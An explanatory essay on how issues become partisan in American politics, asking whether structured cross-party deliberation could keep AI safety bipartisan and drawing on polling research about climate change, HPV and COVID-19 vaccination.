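# Can Structured Deliberation Between Republicans and Democrats Keep AI Safety from Becoming a Partisan Issue?

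## What it means for an issue to become partisan

In American politics, an issue is partisan when a person's party is a good predictor of their position on it. Abortion is partisan in this sense, while aviation safety mostly is not. Neither party had a settled position on artificial intelligence when it became a political issue. Efforts to make it safe may keep the support of both Republicans and Democrats, or they may come to be supported mainly by one party. One proposal for keeping support from both is to bring their supporters together for structured discussion, ideally before their positions harden.

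Partisanship matters in practice because one party can undo what the other has built. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which led to a requirement that developers of the most powerful AI systems report their safety test results to the federal government. A year later, the White House said in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) that companies were reporting these results and disclosing their plans to train powerful models. Donald Trump had promised during his campaign to rescind the order, as Frazier (2025) notes in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, and he did so on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. The text published in the Federal Register (2025) includes the AI order in a list of dozens, alongside orders on vaccination rules for federal workers and sanctions in the West Bank. The revocation immediately halted the main safety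 and transparency requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025).

AI safety means efforts to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) calls a system safe when it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. AI safety is therefore narrower than AI policy, which also includes copyright, jobs and the siting of data centers. Some of those wider disputes still cut across party lines. For example, Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes activists with ties to the conservative Tea Party movement at odds with Trump's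 circle over data centers.

### Gaps, sorting and dislike

Issue polarization is the distance between the two parties' supporters on a policy question. The party gap measures this distance as the difference between Republicans and Democrats in the share who support a position, or in their average score if the survey uses a scale.

Suppose 100 voters, 50 in each party, split evenly on a rule requiring AI developers to report their safety tests. If each party is also evenly split, the party gap is zero. If 45 of the 50 voters in one party favor the rule and only 5 of the 50 in the other do, the gap is 80 points (90 percent versus 10 percent). Overall support is 50 percent in both cases, so a pollster who published only that figure would report no change.

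| Situation | Party A in favor | Party B in favor | All voters in favor | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties evenly split | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 100 | 0 points |
| Views line up with party | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50 of 100 | 80 points |
| Both parties in favor, unequally | 48 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 78 of 100 | 36 points |

The last row shows that there can be a large gap between the parties without a real disagreement. The gap is thirty-six points, but most voters in both parties want the rule, so a politician from either one could vote for it without defying the party's supporters.

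Partisan sorting, in which people's views on an issue come to line up with their party, leads from the first row to the second. Twenty voters in each party might change their minds about the rule. Or 20 of the 25 voters on each side whose views don't fit their party might switch parties, in which case nobody's opinion of the rule changes. The political scientist Morris Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, adds a slower route, in which older voters whose views cross party lines die and younger ones with more consistent views replace them. The evidence he reviews suggests that people more often change their position to fit their party than change their party to fit their position, though one study of abortion found the opposite.

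Political scientists also use "polarization" alone to mean the loss of the political middle. Fiorina uses invented electorates to show that this is logically separate from sorting. He begins with 100 Democrats (70 liberals, 30 conservatives), 100 Republicans (30 liberals, 70 conservatives) and 100 moderate independents. If every moderate becomes a liberal or conservative and joins a party, the middle disappears, but each party can still have a dissenting wing of 30 percent. The gap between the parties' shares of liberals then stays at 40 points. If the conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans change sides instead, and the moderates stay where they are, the gap rises to 100 points.

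Researchers have long disputed whether American voters have moved to the extremes or have only sorted into parties that match their views. Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes, in *Affect, Not Ideology*, call the two camps "maximalists" and "minimalists." Fiorina is a leading minimalist. The dispute matters less for AI safety than it might seem, because sorting alone can turn a policy that half of each party supports into one that only one party supports.

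Affective polarization is dislike of the other party's supporters. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer," on which respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average difference between people's ratings of their own party and the other party rose from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016. Almost all of the rise came from colder ratings of the other party. The dislike also affects decisions outside politics. In one experiment that the paper reviews, participants chose between two high-school students for a college scholarship, and about 80 percent of partisans picked the applicant from their own party. Even when the applicant from the other party had clearly better grades, partisans chose that student no more than 30 percent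 of the time.

Dislike between the parties can grow while their policy differences shrink, so a fall in one does not prove a fall in the other. But the two are connected. Mason (2015) argues that sorting has increased social hostility between the parties. When party, ideology, religion and race line up, voters meet fewer opponents who resemble them in other ways, and can more easily see the other side as a single, alien group. Iyengar and colleagues add that sorting probably leads people to see opponents as more extreme than they are.

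### Why voters follow, and why leaders tend to move first

An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent partisan about what the party's supporters should think. Following such cues can be reasonable. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, starts from the economist Anthony Downs's idea of "rational ignorance." Studying a public question takes hours, and one vote among millions will almost never decide it, so most people sensibly use their time for something else. They still need opinions, so they take them from people they trust. A party is the most convenient source because it covers every subject.

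Borrowing an opinion makes the most sense when a subject is technical. Most adults can work out for themselves what they think about a sales tax, but few know enough to say which AI models are powerful enough to need testing, or what a test result should trigger. Guber describes climate change as a "hard" issue, one that seemed to demand expertise, that became "easy" for many people once it was part of their party identity. Their reactions to it are now quick and stable, and argument does little to change them. The weakness of this shortcut is that people follow cues even when the cues are inaccurate.

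If voters borrow their views on technical subjects from leaders, they cannot sort by party until leaders have taken different sides. Fiorina concludes from the research that politicians and activists do sort first and that attentive voters follow later. His main example is abortion. Since 1972 the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, has asked Americans in which of six circumstances abortion should be legal. The average answer has stayed near four of the six for four decades. Delegates to the two parties' conventions began to diverge before the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, but ordinary Republicans and Democrats took nearly two decades to sort the same way, and they have kept moving apart since 1992. As in the 100-voter example, overall opinion held steady while the gap between the parties grew. Levendusky's *The Partisan Sort* likewise attributes the sorting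 of voters to the increasingly polarized terms in which leaders define politics. Voters surely influence politicians too, since politicians watch them, and the time sorting took on abortion does not predict how long it would take on AI.

Leaders have their own reasons to divide early. They deal daily with activists and donors, the most thoroughly sorted people in the country, and must take positions on details that voters never see. According to Guber, legislators also have less reason to heed their constituents when public attention to an issue fades, so they fall back on the preferences of party factions.

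Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, trace the early stages of partisan division over AI in state legislatures. They name four things that can trigger a party split: how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy field the issue gets attached to. A 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial shows how much the definition can matter. Its supporters first presented it as a safeguard against racial bias and met resistance. After they dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias but kept the requirement that its workings be open to inspection, the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

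The same researchers surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties already differed on method, with 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans preferring formal government regulation to softer oversight. These figures are rough because only about 2 percent of the legislators invited took part. The bills in the study also concerned bail, hiring, insurance and facial recognition rather than catastrophic risk. Still, the results fit the researchers' explanation that early AI policy attracted support from both parties partly because no party cues existed yet, and that the opportunity for such support has since narrowed.

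The overlap between the parties' views on AI has narrowed a good deal in Congress. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* sorted 256 members by their statements and bills. It classed nearly 70 percent of the Republicans as generally positive toward AI and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats as generally critical. The sorting was subjective, as its author says, and about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after their offices objected. It also covers attitudes to AI in general, and a member who is enthusiastic about the technology can still want it tested. NOTUS found voters harder to place by party than their representatives, although a poll that The Washington Times (2026) reported shows Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of AI companies diverging since 2024.

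### Three tests of success

"Keeping AI safety from becoming polarized" could mean a small gap in opinion between Republican and Democratic voters, votes from both parties in Congress, or policy that survives a change of government. Achieving one does not guarantee the others, and each needs its own standard for success.

Among voters, a useful measure is the gap between the parties in support for a specific proposal, polled in the same words every year. Chance alone can produce a gap of about 6 points in a poll of 500 Republicans and 500 Democrats, so requiring no gap at all would be unreasonable. A fair standard for success is a gap below 10 points with majorities of both parties in favor. Failure would be a gap that keeps widening, or majorities on opposite sides. A small gap on a proposal that few people have heard of may show only that voters haven't yet learned where their party's leaders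 stand. It is much stronger evidence that the issue has not become partisan if it persists after prominent Republicans and Democrats have publicly disagreed.

A vote in Congress is usually considered partisan when a majority of one party opposes a majority of the other. By that measure, success is a binding safety law that most Republicans and most Democrats vote for. Guber recalls that the 1970 Clean Air Act amendments passed the Senate with no votes against and the House with one; the 1990 amendments won 89 votes in the Senate and passed the House by 401 to 25. A weaker success would be enough votes from the minority party to reach the 60 that most bills need to advance in the Senate. Failure is a party-line vote, or a bill that one party's leaders never allow to reach the floor.

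Some AI bills still pass almost unanimously. The House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which bars the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. But the parties agree more easily on narrow or light measures than on strong ones, and Jacobson and colleagues warn of a "pseudo-consensus" that may not last once legislators turn to detailed regulation. Agreeing on recommendations is easier still. In 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats jointly endorsed 85 recommendations on AI, but members told NOTUS that much of the cooperation then stalled.

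Survival is the most demanding of the three standards and the slowest to check. A policy meets it if it is still in force and being applied, with money and staff to enforce it, after the party that opposed it or showed less interest takes over the presidency. Biden's reporting requirement failed this test. The AI Safety Institute, the federal body that grew out of the same order, had a mixed result, continuing under Trump as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A policy's legal form matters a lot because a president can cancel an executive order alone, while repealing a statute also takes both chambers of Congress. A federal AI law passed now would not be tested by a change of president until January 2029.

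A policy can survive without the other two kinds of success. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, passed without any Republican votes and divided voters by party for years, but it survived when a Republican president and Congress tried to repeal it in 2017. Conversely, voters in both parties can agree on a safety rule that their leaders never bring to a vote.

Deliberation is organized discussion in which citizens weigh balanced information and competing arguments on a public question before giving their opinions. Intergroup contact is interaction between members of opposed groups, which researchers study as a way to reduce hostility. Deliberation is most directly relevant to the party gap, while contact is most directly relevant to dislike between the parties. Both directly affect only the people who take part, so neither can lead to votes in Congress or a lasting law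 unless the effect spreads to other voters and to lawmakers.

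## How climate change became a partisan issue in the United States

In 1990 Republicans and Democrats were almost equally worried about global warming. In *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, Guber (2013) compared polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 in which Gallup asked, in identical words, how much people personally worried about six environmental problems, including polluted drinking water and the loss of tropical rainforests. Guber added up the answers to give each person a worry score from 0 to 18. In 1990 a liberal Democrat would score only about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican of the same age, education, income, race and sex. The difference was 2.1 points in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010. By 2010 the parties were further apart on global warming than on health care, terrorism, illegal immigration or any other national problem on Gallup's list.

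### The gap from 1997 to 2026

Gallup has a longer series on a simpler question, which asks when the effects of global warming will begin. It first asked this in 1997, when an international climate treaty was in the news. The table shows the percentage who answered that the effects had already begun. The figures up to 2016 come from Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, and those for 2026 from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

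| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48 | 52 | 4 points |
| 2001 | 49 | 61 | 12 points |
| 2004 | 42 | 57 | 15 points |
| 2006 | 45 | 70 | 25 points |
| 2008 | 42 | 76 | 34 points |
| 2010 | 29 | 70 | 41 points |
| 2012 | 40 | 65 | 25 points |
| 2016 | 41 | 75 | 34 points |
| 2026 | 28 | 82 | 54 points |

Sources differ slightly on the starting point. *Climate-Change Views*, an earlier Gallup article by Dunlap, gives 47 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats for 1997. Both sets of figures show almost no gap. Since then, Democrats have risen by at least 30 points and Republicans have fallen by about 20, so an explanation that covers only Republicans leaves out more than half of the change.

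Pew began its series later and asks about the causes of warming. In March 2026, 75 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity (Kennedy and Pula 2026, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*). The gap was already 46 points in 2016, reached 54 in 2019 and has hardly changed since.

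Gallup finds higher shares attributing warming to human activity than Pew does, 90 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans. This is at least partly because Gallup asks people to choose between human activity and natural changes, while Pew also lets them say that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they aren't sure. In Pew's survey, 37 percent of Republicans chose natural patterns and 23 percent said there was no solid evidence, so outright denial that the planet is warming is still a minority view among Republicans.

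### Which events moved the numbers

Accounts of the split usually name four turning points: the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the presidential election of 2000, Al Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*, and the fight in 2009 and 2010 over cap-and-trade, a system in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

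The best evidence comes from the debate over the Kyoto treaty, because researchers polled Americans before and after it. The treaty set limits on greenhouse gas emissions, and on October 6, 1997, President Bill Clinton's administration opened a campaign to build public support for it. In *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) interviewed 688 adults just before the campaign and another 725 just after the negotiations ended. They also found that newspaper stories on global warming rose from 214 in the third quarter of the year to 519 in the fourth, and television stories from 12 to 224.

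*American Opinion on Global Warming*, an article in the magazine Resources, reports that the share of Americans who thought the world had been warming barely changed, from 77 to 79 percent, but that the parties moved apart. Among strong Democrats the share rose from 72 to 86 percent, while among strong Republicans it went from 68 to 69, so the gap grew from 4 points to 17. Belief that warming would continue changed mainly among strong Republicans, falling from 67 to 55 percent. Nearly all the change came from people who said they knew little about the subject. Their party gap on past warming grew from 1 point to 20, compared with 9 to 11 among people who felt well informed. Strong partisans made up only part of each sample, so chance may account for some of this, but the gap also widened on two questions about policy.

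The evidence that the 2000 election made climate change a partisan issue is weak. The Democratic candidate, Gore, had championed the climate treaty as vice president, so the contest could well have tied the issue to party. But Gallup did not ask its question between 1997 and 2001, so its figures cannot separate the effect of the election from that of what followed Kyoto. The gap between the parties also did not widen sharply after George W. Bush took office. It was 12 points in 2001, 10 in 2002 and 15 in 2004.

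Most of the growth in the partisan gap came between 2004 and 2008, and Gore's film came out in the middle of that period. The Breakthrough Institute's *How "An Inconvenient Truth" Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014) notes that the gap between the parties in the share of people who worried at least a fair amount about warming rose from 24 to 35 points between 2006 and 2008. Pew figures in Discover's *McCain v. the GOP, Part Umpteen* (2008) show that the share of Republicans who saw evidence of warming fell 13 points in about a year, to 49 percent. But in Gallup's polling, the gap on whether the effects of warming had begun had already grown by 10 points before the film opened in May 2006, and it was no wider in March 2007, just after the film won its Academy Award. The gap in the share who worried "a great deal" was smaller in 2008 than in 2006. The film may have sped up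 a split that was already under way, but a major United Nations report on climate science, Gore's Nobel Peace Prize and the start of a presidential race also came in those two years.

The House vote on the cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 cannot explain most of the drop in Republican belief that the effects of global warming had begun. In Gallup's annual March polls, the share of Republicans who said so fell from 42 percent in 2008 to 29 percent in 2010, but 10 points of that drop had occurred by March 2009. Republicans may have been reacting to Barack Obama's election, or to the legislation they expected from him. The recession probably contributed too, because the Democratic figure also fell by 8 points over the same year. Republican belief recovered to 40 percent by 2012, after the bill had died.

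None of the four events explains the most recent widening, from 34 points in 2016 to 54 in 2026. Guber gives another reason for caution about single events. Concern about air and water pollution rose and fell with concern about warming, and Republicans drew away from Democrats on those older problems too. A climate film or scientists' leaked emails would not explain a drop in concern about polluted rivers.

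### The case for a Republican backlash

Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Republicans became skeptical of climate change largely in reaction to Democrats. People take cues from leaders they dislike as well as from leaders they trust. On this account, Republicans with no particular view on the issue kept seeing prominent Democrats in the news demanding action, concluded that it was a Democratic cause, and grew more skeptical.

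To test the idea, the researchers combined nearly 200 polls into an index of climate skepticism, with annual values from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly values from 2001 to 2014. Pollsters have worded their questions in many ways over those decades, so an index is the practical way to follow a trend across them. To track what leaders had said, the researchers used a computer to classify thousands of articles from prominent newspapers by their key terms and by the politicians they quoted or mentioned, according to the online magazine Big Think. This gave them a running count of the messages that readers were getting from each party.

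Merkley and Stecula then tested whether party messages preceded changes in public skepticism or followed them, since Democratic politicians might have been responding to shifts in opinion. Their test, for Granger causality, first predicts each quarter's skepticism from skepticism in earlier quarters, then checks whether adding earlier party messages improves the prediction. The same test in reverse shows whether past skepticism helps to predict later messages.

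Democratic messages helped to predict climate skepticism. More of them in one period were followed by more skepticism, including among Republicans. Skepticism did not help to predict the messages. Republican leaders' statements also had some effect, though a weaker one. ZME Science (2020) quotes the paper's conclusion that Democratic cues were "the most consistent factor" in predicting skepticism.

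A prediction of this kind can still mislead if something else drives both series. When Democrats introduce a climate bill, they talk about it in the newspapers while conservative radio hosts attack it, and a count based on newspapers would include only the Democrats' comments. For that reason, Merkley and Stecula added an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants read a statement about the scientific consensus together with a cue from either a Republican or a Democrat. Cues from party leaders made some participants more skeptical, which supported the finding from the news data.

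The experiment makes it more believable that the cues themselves had an effect, but it doesn't establish that they caused most of the partisan divide that developed over three decades. Mechanical Turk users are not a random sample of Americans, and reading one message on a screen is very different from following the news for years. The time series are also short, at 56 quarters and 29 years, which makes it hard to separate several influences that tend to rise and fall together.

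### Organized doubt

A more familiar explanation is that industry and its allies set out to make the science look unsettled. Dunlap and colleagues describe a "denial countermovement" that included fossil fuel companies, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, conservative think tanks and their donors, and a few scientists who rejected the consensus. Guber's review of the historical research reports that conservative foundations and think tanks began organizing at about the time of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, which they saw as raising the threat of international regulation. In 2009, groups such as Americans for Prosperity turned the anger of the Tea Party protests against the climate bill.

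Opinion moved most sharply on whether scientists agreed that global warming was occurring, which was the point the campaign was attacking. In 2008, 54 percent of Republicans told Gallup that most scientists believed it was occurring. Two years later only 38 percent said so, although scientists' views had not changed.

Merkley and Stecula do not deny that the campaign existed, but they argue in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that there are few signs it reached ordinary people directly or did much to change their minds. The 1997 news counts give them some support. In the last quarter of that year, 61 percent of newspaper stories about global warming and 79 percent of television stories contained a statement that it was real, while only 15 and 8 percent, respectively, expressed any doubt. Strong Republicans nonetheless became less convinced during that period that warming would continue.

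But those counts left out talk radio and paid advertising, and Krosnick and colleagues note that both amplified the debate. Dunlap mentions that the radio host Rush Limbaugh was by then attacking both the evidence for warming and proposals to cut emissions. George Marshall, the founder of the British group Climate Outreach, gave a different reply in the Breakthrough exchange, arguing that oil companies and think tanks supplied the arguments and the storyline, and that a confident performer with a good story will usually beat a nervous scientist who cannot speak without caveats.

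Much of this disagreement is about how the conservative campaign influenced voters. A think tank that persuades a senator and a radio host does not need to reach voters itself, and newspapers may never mention it. Dunlap himself suggests that the campaign worked partly by helping to turn Republican leaders into skeptics. If so, the campaign could be an early cause of the partisan divide, with its influence spreading through party cues.

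There is also evidence that doubt about climate science is only part of the problem. *From Doubt to Distrust* uses a survey of 1,808 Republicans and Democrats to estimate how much of the party gap other differences between them can account for. Republicans' lower trust in science in general accounted for more of the gap than their denial of climate science did. This was a single survey without a random sample, and years of argument about the climate may have lowered Republicans' trust in scientists.

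### Republican leaders' own messages

Republicans could also follow skeptical leaders in their own party. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compares two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Following the news is perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' skepticism about climate change, but it does not predict their doubts about evolution. If a general distaste for science explained both, following the news should matter equally for each. Unlike evolution, climate change is something politicians argue about constantly. Tesler's finding is good evidence that leaders shaped opinion, but it also fits the backlash account, because conservatives who follow the news hear from Democrats as well as Republicans.

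Two other studies point more specifically to Republican leaders. The first, a 2012 study by Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, used 74 polls from 2002 to 2010. Guber reports its main result as finding that Republican votes in Congress lowered public concern about climate change, while Democratic statements in favor of action raised it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Democratic messages backfired. Both might be true, either because Democratic statements alarmed Democrats more than they put off Republicans or because worrying about a threat is different from accepting the science behind it. On its own, though, the 2012 study gives Democratic politicians no reason to keep quiet.

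The second study, *Elite Influence on Climate Change Skepticism* (Meyer 2019), comes closer to a natural experiment because it looks at elections for governor that one party barely won. Such results are partly luck, so states that narrowly elected a Republican should otherwise resemble states that narrowly elected a Democrat. Republicans were 11 to 15 percentage points less likely to believe in global warming if a Republican had won. A 2018 draft, *Political Parties and Climate Change Skepticism*, reports no such effect on Democrats.

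This is hard to reconcile with a strong backlash. If hearing from Democrats makes Republicans skeptical, Republicans living under a Democratic governor should have been more skeptical than those living under a Republican one, but they were less skeptical. A defender of the backlash theory could answer that governors say little about the climate and that Republicans were reacting to national figures such as Gore. Still, Meyer's design accounts for hidden common causes better than a comparison of trends can, and the result suggests that a party's own leaders matter a good deal.

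### Dislike of the remedy

People may also deny or play down a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion" in a 2014 paper. In one of their experiments, participants read a scientific statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit over the century, along with a proposed response. When the response was government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, 22 percent of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market and new green technology, 55 percent did. Democrats answered much the same way in both cases. The tendency is not limited to one party, however. In another experiment, supporters of gun control played down the danger of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

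The experiments were small, with fewer than 200 people in each, but the idea explains why Republicans became the skeptics, which party cues do not. Almost every serious proposal for cutting emissions involved taxes, regulation or an international agreement. Dunlap and McCright similarly told Science News in 2008, in *(Political) party animals*, that Republicans might harden their opposition to the science if Obama won and used it to justify costly new policies.

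Solution aversion explains the timing less well. Before the Kyoto debate, 84 percent of strong Republicans thought the government should limit air pollution by businesses, only 4 points fewer than strong Democrats. A decade earlier, a Republican president, Ronald Reagan, had backed a binding treaty to protect the ozone layer. Republican voters therefore had no settled objection to environmental rules that could have made them doubt the science from the start. Party leaders and their allies created the objection to climate rules in particular over the course of the 1990s. Accepting the science and supporting action are also less closely linked than the theory implies. In Pew's 2026 survey, 54 percent of Republicans supported American participation in international efforts on climate change, more than twice the share who accepted that humans are the main cause.

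### Who moved first

Voters divided over climate change later than officials, think tanks and members of Congress did. Krosnick and colleagues recount that officials in President George H. W. Bush's administration opposed a climate treaty in 1989. Conservative think tanks were organizing by about 1992. In Congress, Democrats had voted for environmental measures somewhat more often than Republicans since 1970, and Dunlap dates the wider split to the Republican takeover of the House in 1994. During these years, ordinary Republicans and Democrats still gave pollsters nearly the same answers.

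The news media seem to have followed the politicians. Television networks ran 12 stories on global warming in the three months before the White House began its campaign and 224 in the three months after. The views of strong partisans who knew little about the subject had diverged along party lines by the time the second round of interviews ended in February 1998. Other voters took about another decade to divide. The order of events at the beginning is less certain, because interest groups and Republican officials were both active by the early 1990s and probably encouraged each other.

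Once voters had divided by party on climate change, they also put pressure on their leaders. John McCain, who had proposed limits on carbon emissions in the Senate, won the Republican nomination in 2008, and Dunlap wondered at the time whether Republican voters would move toward his position. By March 2009, the share of Republican voters who thought warming had begun had dropped by 10 points. Guber notes that when Mitt Romney accepted the basic science while seeking the 2012 nomination, critics warned that this was "political suicide."

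More information did not undo the split either. In 1997, the people who knew least were the ones who had moved, but in Gallup's polls from 2009 to 2016, the party gap on whether warming had begun was 45 points among college graduates and 29 among everyone else. McCright and Dunlap (2011) had found the same pattern over the previous decade in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*. More education was associated with greater acceptance of the science among Democrats, but among Republicans the link was weaker or reversed. By 2021, when a deliberative poll brought Americans together to discuss climate policy, the gap had been wide for more than ten years. Both parties' voters still agreed in the 1990s, but their agreement did not stop their leaders from dividing.

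## How vaccination lost its support across the parties

Vaccination kept the support of both parties for more than a decade longer than climate policy did. By 2013 the parties had disagreed about global warming for years, but the Cultural Cognition Project (2013), a team of scholars who study how group values affect perceptions of risk, found almost no such divide over childhood vaccines. More conservative people rated the vaccines as riskier, but the team called the effect "genuinely tiny." Parents' behavior also suggested broad support. Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, reported that vaccination rates for measles, whooping cough and polio had been at least 90 percent for over a decade, and that fewer than 1 percent of children had received no vaccines.

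The exception was the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which had set off a political fight in 2006. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thought the fight was avoidable because an earlier vaccine with the same awkward features had not caused one.

### Hepatitis B and HPV

Hepatitis B and HPV are both sexually transmitted viruses that cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV mainly in the cervix. In the 1990s, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended vaccinating all children against hepatitis B. Most state legislatures let a public health board decide which vaccines schools require, and these boards added hepatitis B one after another with little public attention. Parents heard about the vaccine from their pediatricians. More than 90 percent of young teenagers had received it by the time legislators were fighting over the HPV vaccine.

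*A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) traces the fight over the HPV vaccine Gardasil to choices made by its developer, Merck. Merck first asked federal regulators for fast-track approval, which is reserved for treatments of serious disease. Only women were then known to face a serious enough risk, so the vaccine was introduced as a shot for girls of 11 and 12 against a sexually transmitted infection. Merck then paid for a campaign to get state legislatures to require it for school. Its choice of partner, Women in Government, provoked religious conservatives because the group was known for supporting sex education and opposing limits on abortion. Merck also gave money to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered that schoolgirls be vaccinated. Reporters found the contributions, and the Texas legislature overturned the order before anyone had received a shot under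 it.

Merck was probably in a hurry because GlaxoSmithKline had a rival vaccine on the way. Without the rush, regulators would probably have approved Merck's vaccine for both sexes within about three years, and religious groups had said they would not oppose it as long as no legislature made it compulsory. Dozens of states later considered requiring it, but only Virginia passed a requirement, after Merck agreed to open a factory there. By 2013 a third of adolescent girls and 7 percent of boys had completed the course of shots.

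Kahan's explanation is that people trust experts until they see a question as a contest between their own group and another. He and his colleagues had tested this in an experiment where fictional public health experts argued for and against the HPV vaccine. When each expert took the side participants expected from someone with that expert's values, participants with opposing values moved further apart. The division disappeared when the experts took the unexpected sides.

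The experiment is better evidence than the comparison of the two vaccines, which covers only two cases that differ in several ways. Low HPV vaccine uptake was partly a direct result of having no school requirements. Kahan and Landrum also place the approval of the hepatitis B vaccine in the late 1990s, "just a few years" before the HPV dispute, but doctors began vaccinating newborns in 1991, according to ABC News' *Changes to hepatitis B vaccine recommendations could leave millions of children vulnerable*. American politics became much more partisan in the 15 years between then and the HPV dispute, so a quiet introduction may have been easier in 1991. Finally, Kahan's research groups people by cultural outlook, such as their views on traditional gender roles, which overlaps with party but isn't the same.

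### How the HPV dispute stayed in the news

News coverage prolonged the political side of the dispute after the legislative campaign collapsed. In a 2015 summary of their research for The Society Pages, the political scientist Erika Franklin Fowler and the health policy researcher Sarah Gollust report that the earliest stories did not focus on politics. But once reporters began covering arguments between politicians, they kept returning to them, even after states moved on to milder measures such as public education and insurance coverage. Stories about a measles outbreak in early 2015 still mentioned a 2011 attack on Perry's order by a rival for the Republican presidential nomination.

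*The Content and Effect of Politicized Health Controversies* (Fowler and Gollust, 2015) linked news coverage of the HPV vaccine in all 50 states to a national survey. Where coverage had been more political, people were less supportive of HPV vaccine requirements and of state immunization programs generally, and had less confidence in doctors and government. States with more political coverage may have differed in other ways, so the researchers also showed some respondents news stories about the conflict. Among people who had probably not heard of the controversy before, these stories clearly lowered confidence in doctors, but the evidence that they lowered support for immunization programs was marginal.

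Other studies found less damage. Earlier research by Gollust, described by Medical Xpress (2010), found that controversy reduced support for HPV vaccine laws but left support for other vaccines unchanged. In the summer of 2020, Fowler, Nagler and colleagues gave 3,012 adults news articles about HPV vaccination or masks (*Effects of politicized media coverage*, 2022). Articles that stressed political conflict made people more confused and upset but did not change their views on policy. The HPV dispute therefore probably did not turn many Americans against other vaccines.

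### COVID-19, from agreement to a gap of 29 points

Republicans and Democrats responded to the pandemic similarly at first. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2020, 84 percent of Republicans and 89 percent of Democrats approved of canceling large gatherings. By the fall, only about half of Republicans still supported travel restrictions, while Democratic support remained higher.

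Republicans and Democrats were divided over COVID-19 vaccination before a vaccine existed. *Why are some people reluctant to be vaccinated for COVID-19?*, which used a survey from May and June 2020, found that party was already strongly associated with whether people intended to get vaccinated. Republican leaders had often played down the danger of the disease, which gave their supporters less reason to want protection. But Republicans also had a reason to support the vaccine, because Trump's administration was paying to speed up its development. Democrats, meanwhile, had doubts about a vaccine rushed out before an election. Kamala Harris, their candidate for vice president, said in an October debate that she would take a vaccine if doctors recommended it, but not if only Trump did.

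That month, Baxter-King and colleagues asked nearly 15,000 people whether they would take a free, safe and effective vaccine, and varied who endorsed it. About two-thirds said they were likely to take it when the question named no endorser. Trump's endorsement lowered the figure by 9 points on average, because it put off Democrats far more than it encouraged strong Republicans. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised the figure by more than 5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

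After Joe Biden took office, vaccination became his administration's campaign, and Trump did little to publicize his support for it. Among people still unvaccinated in spring 2021, 79 percent of Democrats but only 45 percent of Republicans said they were likely to get the shot. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that by October, 91 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans had been vaccinated. When Trump recommended the vaccine at events that fall, some of his crowds booed him.

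### The spread to childhood vaccines

There were faint signs of a party divide over childhood vaccines before the pandemic. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* describes a survey of 518 people, taken after the 2016 election, in which Trump voters were more hesitant about vaccines than other voters. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for conservatism and belief in conspiracy theories. In a second study, with 316 people, reading Trump's old anti-vaccine tweets made his supporters more hesitant. Neither sample was representative.

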